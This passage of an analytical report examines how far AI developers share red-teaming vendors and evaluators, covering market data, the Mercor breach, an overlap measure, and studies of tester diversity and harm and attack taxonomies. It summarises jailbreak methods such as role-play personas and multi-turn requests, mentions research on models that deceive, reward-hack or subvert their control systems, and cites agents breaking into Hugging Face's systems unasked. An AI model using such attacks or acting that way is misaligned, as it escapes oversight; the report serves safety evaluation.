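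A vendor's share of the data market is not a reliable measure of its share of red teaming, because these revenue figures include other services and no vendor reports red teaming separately. Surge now markets environments as its biggest product, and Contrary Research writes that Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a single year. Such orders could double a vendor's revenue without any increase in its red teaming.

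According to Contrary Research, Surge charges from 50% more than its competitors to ten times as much, so the same money may buy far fewer hours there. Mercor's revenue is gross, so it includes what the company pays its contractors. A Chinese summary of the same financial documents, 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026), puts their share at about two thirds.

Even the size of the market is unclear. Contrary Research calculates that Surge has between 1.7% and 17% of it. It divided Surge's 2024 revenue by several estimates of the market's size, one of which is a forecast for 2031.

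The 91% figure has a different limitation. It measures Mercor's dependence on developers, and a developer's dependence on Mercor could be much smaller. OpenAI was a prominent customer of Scale, for example, but an OpenAI spokesperson said that Scale had met only a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs. Conversely, Chinese labs bring Mercor 2% of its revenue, but Mercor might still do a large part of some Chinese lab's outside work.

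### Scale's customers leave

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI unit. Scale was also supplying Meta's competitors, and the deal raised concerns that Meta might learn what they were developing. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, at first signalled that the company would remain a customer, telling a conference in Paris, "We don't want to ice the ecosystem."

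A week later, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reported that OpenAI was leaving Scale AI. Reuters had already reported that Google planned to leave, and Contrary Research later listed Microsoft and xAI among the customers that had ended their contracts.

For OpenAI, at least, Meta's investment was only one cause. The spokesperson told Metz that OpenAI had already been winding down its work with Scale, having concluded over the previous six to twelve months that it needed more specialised expertise than Scale could provide. It was relying more on newer vendors, including Mercor.

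Mercor's annualised revenue (a short period's revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $100 million in March 2025 to more than $450 million in September. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that Scale's former customers might account for part of the increase. They cannot account for all of it, because the period measured starts three months before the deal.

The departures seem to have shifted the overlap to other vendors more than they reduced it. OpenAI and Google shared Scale as a vendor before the deal and Mercor after it, and Anthropic is also among Mercor's top customers. Even Meta, which owns nearly half of Scale, was buying from Mercor in early 2026. OpenAI did reduce the overlap in 2025 by dropping Surge, which Anthropic and Google also used, but it kept its contracts with Mercor and Invisible.

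The market may have become somewhat less concentrated. Handshake entered only in 2025, and micro1 grew fivefold in the eight months to August 2026. How much each developer buys from each vendor is not public, so it is unclear whether any two developers now share less of their supply.

### The Mercor breach

The next shock to the market came in March 2026, when a group known as TeamPCP used an attack on the security scanner Trivy to steal the credentials of a maintainer of LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. The group then published two poisoned versions of the library. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that these were available for roughly 40 minutes. The attackers got passwords and access keys from anyone who installed one. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

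A second group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have Mercor's data and began auctioning it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that samples on the group's website appeared to include Slack data and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The data totaled about four terabytes, according to court filings and the hackers. About three quarters was recorded interviews and identity documents, and most of the rest was source code. A class action filed on 1 April alleged that the breach had exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud.

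Mercor worked inside the data pipelines of several developers at once, so its customers also worried that the stolen files might reveal how each of them selected data, instructed labellers and trained models. Nolan described the reports of stolen client data as unconfirmed. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but continued its projects, and Anthropic made no public comment.

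By July, Meta had still not resumed work with Mercor, according to 茄子. This seemed to do Mercor little harm. Its annualized revenue was $2 billion in June, and *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers. Mercor was then in talks with investors at twice its valuation from the previous October.

The breach is the clearest public example of a common-cause failure among these suppliers, meaning that several companies were exposed together because of one thing they shared. The companies may have lost secrecy, but no model failed as a result. The breach is not direct evidence of whether Mercor's testers overlook the same flaws at each client. It does suggest another risk of shared red teaming, which is that someone who stole a vendor's test plans could see what several developers had never tested for. Neither Nolan nor The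 Next Web reports that the stolen files included such plans.

### The same people under several names

If testers work for several vendors, developers who hire different vendors could still get the same testers. No one has published a count of such testers, and the available evidence is indirect.

Some platforms that look like separate employers belong to the same company. The encyclopedia article *Surge AI* cites 2023 reporting that Surge appeared to own at least three worker platforms, Data Annotation, Task Up and Get Hybrid. Scale has had two, Remotasks and Outlier. A person with accounts on all five might therefore be working for two companies, and counting platforms would overstate the number of separate pools of workers.

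Mercor's contractors can also have other employers. TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share* describes Mercor advertising for start-up chief technology officers or co-founders, who could give it access to their companies' code. This doesn't show that contractors' other employers are rival vendors.

Vendors' own staff also move between vendors. Forbes' *The AI Talent Wars Have Hit Data Labeling* (2026) reports that Mercor sent micro1 employees unsolicited job offers with cash signing bonuses. Staff who switch could bring recruitment tests and working methods with them, which would make the two vendors' contractor pools more alike even if no contractor belonged to both.

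Subcontracting can hide overlap completely, because two developers could hire unrelated vendors and receive work from the same people. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on China's data industry, describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through many layers of subcontractors until the price was 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. About 5% of the resulting data was carefully labelled and the rest was padding. Huxiu also accuses data companies of selling model makers practice packages from a common source to raise their models' benchmark scores. The article concerns training data in China, so it shows that the problem is possible, but not that it affects red teaming elsewhere.

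### Evaluators that work for several developers

Specialist evaluators are far smaller than data vendors, and their clients are easier to identify because both sides usually announce the arrangement. METR has the widest reach. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise on the risk of AI agents inside a developer acting against the developer's wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and each gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

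The autumn agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI expanded METR's access inside both companies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's team at Anthropic has six people, who use company equipment and workspace. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators and said it was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's four embedded assessors.

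Irregular, which runs cybersecurity tests, also serves several developers. In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as clients after one flaw in Irregular's test environment affected all three.

| Evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Employee-like access | Embedded assessor | Early-2026 pilot | Early-2026 pilot |
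| Irregular | Cybersecurity tests | Cybersecurity tests | | Cybersecurity tests |
| Apollo Research | | Embedded assessor | | |
| Transluce | | Embedded assessor | | |
| Goodfire | | Embedded assessor | | |
| SecureBio | Evaluator | | | |
| Accenture | Evaluator | | | |

The table covers only arrangements announced or reported in 2026, so an empty cell does not mean that an evaluator has never worked for that developer. Even so, two evaluators each had arrangements with at least three developers.

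The evaluators examine very different things, and much of their work isn't red teaming. METR's first report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing how well the company's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which is when a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

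Apollo Research's work is closer to red teaming. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for signs that OpenAI's models try to subvert their own alignment, that of their successors, or the systems that control them. The team will study whether training rewards this behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect it in the models' reasoning.

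Sharing an evaluator therefore matters most when it examines the same thing at each developer, as METR did in its pilot by asking four companies the same set of questions. A common method makes the results easier to compare, but a gap in it may lead METR to miss the same problem at all four companies.

The overlap is smaller than the list of names suggests because evaluators get more access at some developers than at others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called OpenAI's four assessors credible but agreed with the researchers who spoke to NPR that the programme fell short of its promise of employee-level access. METR may find a flaw at Anthropic but miss the same flaw at OpenAI because it has less access there.

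Confidentiality also limits how much one developer can benefit from what an evaluator learns at another. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's report, and METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. That evidence concerned the pace of research, and Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. If similar rules covered newly discovered flaws, an evaluator could work the same way for its next client but couldn't share the flaws it had already found.

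### A better measure of overlap

The useful question is how much of their testing two developers get from the same place. Let s₁ᵥ be the share of developer 1's testing hours that vendor v supplies, and let s₂ᵥ be the same for developer 2. If someone picks one hour at random from each developer, the chance that both hours come from the same vendor is

Σ s₁ᵥs₂ᵥ

with the sum taken over all vendors. It is 0 if the developers have no vendor in common and 1 if both get every hour from the same one. In-house hours count towards each developer's total but add nothing to the overlap, because another developer cannot buy them. Competition authorities use a close relative of this measure, the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of companies' market shares.

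Here is an invented example with three developers and three vendors:

| | In-house | Vendor P | Vendor Q | Vendor R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Developer 2 | 20% | 50% | 0% | 30% |
| Developer 3 | 50% | 10% | 20% | 20% |

Developers 1 and 2 share only vendor P, but their overlap is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Developers 1 and 3 share two vendors, but their overlap is only 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.10. Developers 2 and 3 also share two vendors and have an overlap of 0.11. The first pair is therefore the least independent, although a list of who buys from whom, like the one at the start of this section, would make it look the most independent.

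Suppose, in the same example, that a competitor buys P, and developers 1 and 2 both move their hours from P to a new vendor, S. Their overlap stays at 0.30. If developer 2 instead divides those hours equally between S and another new vendor, the overlap falls to 0.15.

Hidden subcontracting raises the figure. If Q and R both pass their work to the same subcontractor, developers 1 and 2 have another 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 in common, for a total of 0.36. Someone who knew only the names on the contracts would still calculate 0.30.

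An average over all testing can also hide a complete overlap for one kind of risk. Suppose two developers each get 2% of their testing hours from the same biosecurity evaluator. This adds only 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 to their overall overlap. But if those are the only hours either developer spends on biological risks, their overlap for biology is 1. The measure is therefore more informative when calculated separately for each kind of risk.

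Nobody can yet calculate how much AI developers' red-teaming suppliers overlap, because that requires data on hours by supplier and, ideally, by risk and subcontractor. Overlap alone also would not establish that a shared supplier attacks different developers' models in similar ways.

### Reasons to expect a smaller overlap

Developers can do without vendors, and some have. Cohere, one of Surge's earliest customers, moved its data annotation in-house in 2023. Meta relied heavily on AI to create and label training data for its Llama 4 model. Palazzolo's *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* notes that customers have sometimes cut their spending on data vendors. These examples concern training data, but in-house staff and automated attackers also do some of the red teaming, which reduces the overlap between developers.

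Most of Surge's customers also buy from its rivals, according to Contrary Research. Buying from several vendors makes it more likely that two developers will share a vendor, but it usually reduces how much of their testing comes from any one vendor. Under the 1980s theory, it also helps each developer directly, provided that the vendors have different strengths. Vendors that recruit the same kinds of professionals through similar screening tests might have the same strengths.

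Surge has more than a million workers in 50 countries, and Turing has a pool of over three million developers. Handshake can recruit from 18 million students and alumni, though most of them have presumably never tested a model. Mercor pays about 30,000 contractors a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

With pools this large, two clients of one vendor may not get the same people. If Surge separately picked 50 workers at random from a million for each of two developers' projects, the expected number of people on both would be 0.0025. But vendors don't pick at random. If only 1,000 of the million had the right skills, the expected number would be 2.5, and it would be higher still if the vendor preferred workers who had done well on earlier red-teaming projects. Different people can also miss the same flaws if the vendor has selected and trained them the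 same way.

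## Do red-teamers from the same pool attack in the same way?

Recruitment, training, pay and similar briefs could all lead a vendor's testers to attack in the same way. An experiment could check this by giving testers from two vendors the same brief and model, but nobody seems to have published one. The evidence comes from studies of single groups and from one comparison of three groups that had different briefs and attacked different models.

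Attacks can look different and still expose the same failure. A tester who gets an insult beginning with A and then asks for one beginning with B teaches the developer nothing new, because one fix would cover both. Getting a model to grant a request in Thai that it refuses in English does reveal something new, because the English fix has not worked in Thai. Few studies check which fixes cover which attacks, so deciding whether a difference matters often takes some guesswork.

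### Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes one of the best-documented exercises, which predates ChatGPT. Anthropic hired 324 people in the United States, nearly all through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. It asked them to "make the AI behave badly" and gave them a short list of example topics, but otherwise let them choose their own. They made 38,961 attacks.

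About 50 of the workers made some 80% of those attacks, more than 600 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. The chance that two randomly chosen attacks came from the same person was therefore at least 1.3%, as it would be if about 77 people had contributed equally. By this measure, the group of 324 was equivalent to at most 77 people, and to fewer if they attacked in similar ways.

Some workers also reused templates such as "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y", changing only X and Y. Because these attacks differ only in wording, thousands more would have taught Anthropic very little.

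The workers left at least two gaps. One was requests for harmful programs. Ganguli and colleagues saw none, even though the models had been trained on some Python code. If each of the 324 workers had a 1% chance of trying this, the chance that none would was only about 4%. Anthropic could have suggested such requests, but it preferred to give workers few instructions and encourage creativity.

Anthropic's own staff found the other gap. When they asked a model to play a malevolent character, for example by entering "4chan mode" (after the anonymous web forum), it produced offensive output. The crowdworkers' data contained no attacks of this type. In this case a second group of testers did find a new class of failure, though the staff also knew the models better than the crowdworkers did.

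### Who gets hired

Many people who build red-teaming tests have similar training. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners in eight countries who create or reuse red-teaming datasets. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. None had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming, although a few had done so on other projects.

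Nineteen of the 22 red-teamers tested only single prompts. One of the other three had found that a model may refuse to explain how to build a bomb when asked directly, then give detailed instructions after several turns that hide the aim. A model could pass every test the 19 ran and still have this failure.

Background can also affect which harms people think are worth testing. One interviewee's team was building a dataset about social stigmas and kept only the stigmas that looked reasonable to the team and to people living in the US. A team in another country would probably have kept a different set.

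These interviews are weak evidence about commercial vendors, because Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found their participants through public datasets and only three worked in industry. Ren and colleagues reached contractors in China. Of their 17 interviewees, 15 were men, and the average age was 26. But Ren and colleagues found some of them through earlier interviewees, which tends to bring in similar people. One contractor said his company also recruits "high-quality users" to attack alongside the professionals, so at least one supplier recruits beyond the usual candidates.

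It is harder to show that similar people make similar attacks. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area, whom other Koreans often stereotype as less able. Each had 45 minutes to make a chatbot express that stereotype. They made 82 attacks and judged 52 successful and 14 ambiguous.

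The participants drew on their own lives. A private tutor, for example, had the model play a parent who interviews a tutor from a regional university and then phones a friend to disparage him. Someone who had never looked for tutoring work might not have thought of that scene, though the study included no outsiders for comparison.

Their methods differed less from person to person. Kim and colleagues had offered everyone six prompt templates, and most participants kept them open as they worked. Seventeen of the 20 used role-play, the method that Anthropic's staff had found and its crowd had missed. One participant used it in five of eight attacks, changing the character from a job interviewer to a member of an online forum to a friend giving advice about a blind date. These look like changes in wording rather than in method. But the group also found a method that was not among the templates.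 They pushed a model that had already complied towards harsher language. Seven people tried this, in nine attacks, and judged all nine successful.

Screening can also exclude useful people. Kim and colleagues turned away seven applicants who showed possible signs of trauma. This is a sensible protection, but the people a stereotype has hurt most may know it best, so a vendor that screens this way may lose some of the knowledge it wanted from red-teamers.

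A larger experiment did compare insiders with outsiders. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had 225 people hold 8,360 conversations with a chatbot at Google DeepMind. When the aim was to elicit hate speech or stereotypes about a demographic group, members of that group carried out half of the attacks and outsiders carried out the rest. Insiders and outsiders succeeded about equally often.

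The people who judged the conversations differed more. Members of the targeted group said the chatbot had broken the rule on hate speech in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for other judges. The figures for stereotypes were 44% and 41%, a gap that could be due to chance. Members were more likely to object to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. A vendor that hired varied attackers but only one kind of judge could provoke these failures without ever reporting them.

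There is less evidence on professions. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which medical professionals found clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked. Ganguli and colleagues had the opposite experience. Some crowdworkers asked for instructions for making bombs or methamphetamine, which takes no expertise, but Anthropic didn't know whether those workers had the expertise to tell if the answers were right.

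### Languages and countries

Singapore's media regulator, IMDA, deliberately recruited people with different backgrounds for its red-teaming exercise in late 2024. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how 54 experts from nine countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, tested four models. Before testing, each national group chose the three kinds of bias that concerned it most.

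India's group put caste first, and South Korea's included physical appearance. Vietnam's included age, and its members were worried about bias against the young, whereas most Western discussion is about bias against the old. Malaysia and Singapore, however, picked the same three categories, and gender, geography and social class each appeared on five of the nine lists.

The experts produced 1,335 successful attacks, and 9.5% of them fell into a category that IMDA had reserved for country-specific biases. If IMDA had used only its four common categories, the testers might never have looked for many of these biases. Knowing about caste bias in India affects which failures a tester can find, as well as how the tester words the prompt.

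Prompts in regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the successes, and prompts in English for the rest. This share doesn't measure how often prompts in each language succeeded, and IMDA notes that the testers' fluency affected it. In a later exercise, though, AI applications were again weaker in regional languages than in English, according to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*. That exercise, IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), involved more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries and tested whether the applications leak data.

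Of all the differences between testers, language seems most likely to change what they find. One of Alvarado Garcia's interviewees gave the example of a model that was asked in English whether long phone use harms eyesight and replied with a sarcastic warning about going blind. When asked the same question in Chinese, the model dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on. Someone who read only English would have seen only the first failure.

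### What the brief changes

Weidinger and colleagues wanted to control which kinds of attacks their testers tried. For each conversation, a program filled in a template with random values: a rule to make the chatbot break, how hostile to be, a type of use such as entertainment, and sometimes a demographic group to target. The tester chose the topic.

They then compared the results with Anthropic's 2022 data, a public exercise at the hacker conference DEF CON, and ordinary conversations that users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each source and sorted them into 20 topics. The table shows six of the topics, as percentages calculated from their counts.

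| Topic | Anthropic's crowd | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | under 1% |
| Gender and race bias | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Passwords and account security | under 1% | 12% | under 1% | 3% |
| Personal and financial data | 3% | 13% | under 1% | 1% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | under 1% | 1% | 30% |
| Image analysis and software | under 1% | under 1% | 0% | 13% |

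The three red teams concentrated on quite different topics. Every pair of teams overlapped by between 34% and 41%, calculated by taking the smaller of the two teams' shares for each of the 20 topics and adding these up. But the teams differed in their people, their briefs and the models they attacked, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered most. The sorting into topics also used whole conversations, so the shares partly reflect how the models replied.

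Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions do not give broader coverage than structured ones. Their counts don't show that structured instructions give broader coverage either. The three most common topics made up 56% of the structured STAR conversations, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. The structured instructions mainly directed testers to the areas Weidinger and colleagues wanted tested.

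The approach worked well within that area. The attacks covered most combinations of race and gender fairly evenly, and the results suggested that the chatbot was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. Analysing race and gender separately had not revealed a significant difference. Testers with an open brief might have found the same pattern, but probably not with enough conversations in each combination to be confident of it. The pool still limited the work, because Weidinger and colleagues could not recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as planned.

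The bottom row of the table is the most worrying. Image analysis and software made up 13% of the conversations that users flagged, but only 12 of the 11,626 red-team conversations. That looks like a correlated blind spot across three separately recruited groups. The design of the exercises may explain the gap better than the choice of testers. For example, STAR's testers could not upload files, and testers from a different supplier would have faced the same restriction. The gap doesn't prove that the red teams missed anything dangerous, since users also flag ordinary mistakes.

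In the simulation by Feffer and colleagues, changing the kind of harm named in the brief typically changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24. Changing the model under attack changed them by a factor of 1.31. The choice of harm therefore mattered nearly as much as the choice of model, at least for an AI attacker.

Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% of the time when they didn't, but other differences among the five original sets of instructions might explain the gap. Examples may also make attacks less varied. The success rate doesn't measure variety, but Kim's participants relied heavily on the templates they received.

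Instructions that name a very specific harm can succeed less often than general ones. Against GLM-5.2, the largest model with public weights that Feffer and colleagues attacked, instructions about physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time. Instructions that named the manufacture of the poison ricin succeeded 5.3% of the time, apparently because the model had stronger safeguards against such requests. Two developers who both asked a vendor to concentrate on ricin could therefore both overestimate how safe their models are.

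### Pay, time and shared tricks

The four human exercises rewarded testers in different ways, and their attacks differed greatly in length:

| Exercise | Reward | Length of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowd | Mostly a fixed sum per five conversations | Mostly one to four turns |
| STAR | Pay for time worked | 16.4 turns on average |
| Singapore, 2024 | Points for each success, more for using fewer prompts | One prompt in 86.1% of successes |
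| Korean universities | $38 for the whole session | 6.7 turns on average |

Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, whether or not the attacks succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues point out that this rewards speed, which could explain the templates. Weidinger and colleagues paid by the hour so that nobody had a reason to rush.

IMDA came closest to paying testers for successful attacks. A successful attack earned three points if it took one prompt, two if it took two and one if it took three, because IMDA wanted short prompts that it could turn into an automated test. It also limited attacks to three prompts, so no tester, whatever their background, could report a failure that took more than three prompts to appear.

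IMDA also tried to reward variety. A team got ten extra points for every ten attacks the judges considered unique. Covering four of the five categories earned only five points, less than a team could get from two more single-prompt successes. The successes were still spread fairly evenly, with each of the four common categories accounting for between 19.0% and 26.1%, possibly because the experts cared more about the subject than the points.

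Nobody seems to have compared human red-teamers paid per success with those paid a flat rate. The nearest evidence is *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), which followed three runs of an automated attacker over twelve rounds. Attacks aimed at the same behaviour lost 37% to 39% of their variety, while the success rate stayed above its starting level. Some of the loss came from changes in the length of the attacks. People paid per success might also settle on attacks that work, though they can get bored with an attack even while it still earns them money.

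Time limits may have a similar effect. Feffer and colleagues found exercises lasting from 30 minutes to two weeks. Fourteen of Kim's 20 participants said that 45 minutes was too short. Most had got stuck at first and improved quickly after their first success, so a short session may end just as a tester has mastered one method, before they have any reason to try another. Testing this would require giving similar people different amounts of time, which none of these studies did.

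The evidence on copying is even weaker. Some of Kim's participants said they would have liked to see prompts that had worked for others. Two of Alvarado Garcia's interviewees became interested in red teaming after seeing people share their attacks online. Sharing a trick makes each tester more effective but may discourage testers from inventing their own. Tricks posted in public and published lists of harms and techniques reach every vendor's workers, so a developer can't avoid this kind of similarity by changing vendors.

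### How much variety does a large pool provide?

The big vendors' enormous pools are one reason not to worry. Suppose one worker in a hundred would think to test whether a model writes harmful code. A team of 50 workers picked at random would have a 39% chance of including at least one of them, and a team of 500 would have a 99% chance. Two developers who each hired a large random team from the same vendor would be unlikely to both miss this test.

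Screening can cancel out the variety that a larger pool brings. If a vendor's test happens to exclude the people who would think of an unusual attack, hiring more workers who pass the test won't help find it. A large pool also adds less variety than its size suggests if a few prolific workers make most of the attacks, as they did for Anthropic.

Individual skill may also matter more than the choice of vendor. Ganguli and colleagues estimated how good each worker was at getting harmful replies and found that some were particularly effective. Two clients of one vendor might get very different results depending on whom it sent them. But a vendor that knows its best attackers has good reason to send them to all its important clients, which would make the clients' tests more alike. And the estimate measured how harmful the replies were, so a worker could score well by repeating one good trick.

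A third argument is that a good brief can spread testers' effort across different harms, whoever the testers are. STAR supports this for harms that the developer has already thought of. An open brief has an advantage for harms that the developer hasn't anticipated. When reviewers sorted a sample of 1,000 attacks by Anthropic's crowdworkers into 20 categories, "Other" was one of the common labels, so the workers were finding kinds of attack that the people who wrote the categories had not anticipated.

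Much of the variety in a large pool may be of little use. Testers can easily vary the characters and settings in their attacks, and automated attackers can do the same by adopting invented personas, although *PersonaTeaming* (2025) warns that these personas are a poor substitute for human expertise and experience. A developer that already has a thousand English-speaking testers will probably find more new failures by hiring ten who speak Thai, or by letting the existing ones upload files, than by hiring a thousand more from another vendor.

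## Do shared attack lists and automated tools narrow what gets tested?

Red-teamers often work from a harm taxonomy, which lists harmful outputs or actions to look for, and an attack taxonomy, which lists techniques to use. If every developer relied on the same lists, a harm missing from them could go untested everywhere. Automated attackers and graders can have the same gaps, because researchers often build them from these lists.

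### Harm lists

The industry consortium MLCommons publishes AILuminate, a safety benchmark with twelve categories of harm. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), several leading developers use the MLCommons taxonomy as a reference point, but many organisations keep their own definitions.

The table compares AILuminate with three other lists. One is Meta's list from Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reproduces that list. The other two come from *HarmProfile* (2026), which studies the harmful material leading models can produce, and *BELLS-O* (2026), which tests systems that supervise other models. "No" means a list has no top-level category for the harm, though its tests may touch on it.

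| Harm | AILuminate | Llama Guard 3 | HarmProfile | BELLS-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, mass-casualty weapons, self-harm, hate, sexual content, privacy, other crimes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Defamation, intellectual property, expert advice | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sexual exploitation of children | Yes | Yes | No | Within harm to minors |
| Other sex crimes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Elections or politics | Within expert advice | Yes | Yes | No |
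| Cyberattacks | Within non-violent crimes | Within non-violent crimes | Yes | Yes |
| Fraud | Within non-violent crimes | Within non-violent crimes | Yes | Within manipulation |
| Misinformation | No | No | Yes | Within manipulation |
| Abuse of tools that run code | No | Yes | No | No |
| Attacks on AI models | No | No | Yes | No |
| Cheating, plagiarism and spam | No | No | No | Yes |

All four lists cover the seven harms in the first row, while each of the last three rows appears in only one. But the lists are not independent, since Meta's fourteen categories include all twelve of AILuminate's, and BELLS-O took some of its categories from a review of earlier taxonomies. HarmBench, a popular test set from 2024, also drew on earlier taxonomies, according to Alvarado Garcia and colleagues.

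None of the four lists has an obvious category for an AI agent that does something dangerous without being asked, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. AILuminate judges one reply to one prompt, so it is unlikely to detect this. METR and Apollo Research look for such behaviour, so a developer's testing may cover it even if these lists don't.

Tests with similar labels can also cover different things. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) maps risks from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to AILuminate's categories. It matches cyber offence to violations of intellectual property and privacy, whereas Meta's list puts hacking under non-violent crimes. A developer using this mapping could report that it had tested for cyber offence without asking its model for malware.

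### Attack lists

Attack taxonomies have less in common. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families, based partly on a red-teaming challenge. Wang and colleagues use eleven attack styles, ten of them similar to those in Rainbow Teaming, an earlier automated method. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) collects attacks from 932 security papers and sorts them into six techniques.

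| Kind of attack | Guarding the Guardrails | Wang and colleagues | Iyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised wording | Encoding and obfuscation | Slang, misspellings, word play, technical terms, uncommon dialects | Obfuscation |
| Persuasion | Persuasion | Emotional manipulation, authority manipulation | Persuasion and deception |
| Role play and fiction | Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Role play, hypotheticals, historical scenarios | No separate category |
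| Conflicting instructions | Privilege escalation, goal-conflicting attacks | No | Instructional |
| Overloading the model's attention | Cognitive overload | No | No |
| Data poisoning | Yes | No | No |
| Images or sound | No | No | Cross-modal |
| Instructions hidden in outside data | No | No | Indirect injection |
| Use of the model's internal workings | No | No | Model internals |
| A plain harmful request | No | Yes | No |

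Only disguised wording and persuasion have a category in all three. Some of the differences arise because Wang and colleagues consider only one-line prompts. Others may come from inconsistent naming. Iyer and colleagues found 29 names for a single attack across 376 papers, so two vendors could report the same technique under different names without noticing.

To see what public benchmarks test, Iyer and colleagues paired each of their six techniques with four possible aims: harmful output, hijacked tools, stolen information and disrupted service. HarmBench covers four of the 24 combinations, all aimed at harmful output. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two benchmarks for AI agents, both cover the same two others. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT cover no additional combinations. At least 18 combinations have no public test. These include every combination aimed at disrupting a service,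 although one published attack of that kind can make a model generate 46 times as much text.

That count may overstate the gap. Iyer and colleagues found no published attacks for four of the 18 combinations that the benchmarks don't cover. The six that they do cover are only a quarter of the total, but they contain about 80% of the individual attack types in the taxonomy. Developers may also have private tests for some of the other 18.

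### How a list steers the work

An attack list affects how testers divide their time, which results count, and when they consider the job finished. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models resist jailbreaks, shows all three effects. It ran 264 harmful requests on eight models with public weights, first as written and then rewritten as jailbreaks. The jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe replies from 11.1% to 18.7%.

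Each of the eleven harms on the list got 24 requests, so defamation got as many as mass-casualty weapons. To choose the requests, Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 existing prompts on twelve models and kept those for which an automated grader judged at least two replies unsafe. They then favoured prompts that most of the models had handled safely, because a jailbreak can be tested only where a safeguard already works. This makes sense for measuring jailbreaks, but prompts about a harm that the grader cannot recognise would rarely pass the first filter.

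Grading also affected which attacks counted. Maple and colleagues used twelve attacks but left one out of the results because their grader could not handle it. They also dropped the expert advice category because AILuminate's rules for it require only a disclaimer, and someone who uses a jailbreak has already decided to ignore disclaimers.

To decide when testing was complete, Maple and colleagues aimed for at least one attack in each of the eight categories in their attack taxonomy. The categories contain 17 mechanisms, and each attack counts towards only one, so twelve attacks must leave at least five mechanisms untested. They say clearly that their coverage is by category, but a reader who saw "eight out of eight" might think the test had covered every mechanism.

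Attack lists also spread when practitioners reuse datasets. Ten of the 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had built on existing datasets, and they usually kept the definitions of harm that came with them. One had used OpenAI's moderation tool to find adversarial prompts, then kept only those that produced replies Llama Guard classified as harmful, so the dataset could contain only harms that both classifiers detected. The practitioner considered it representative because it had examples from every category of a published taxonomy.

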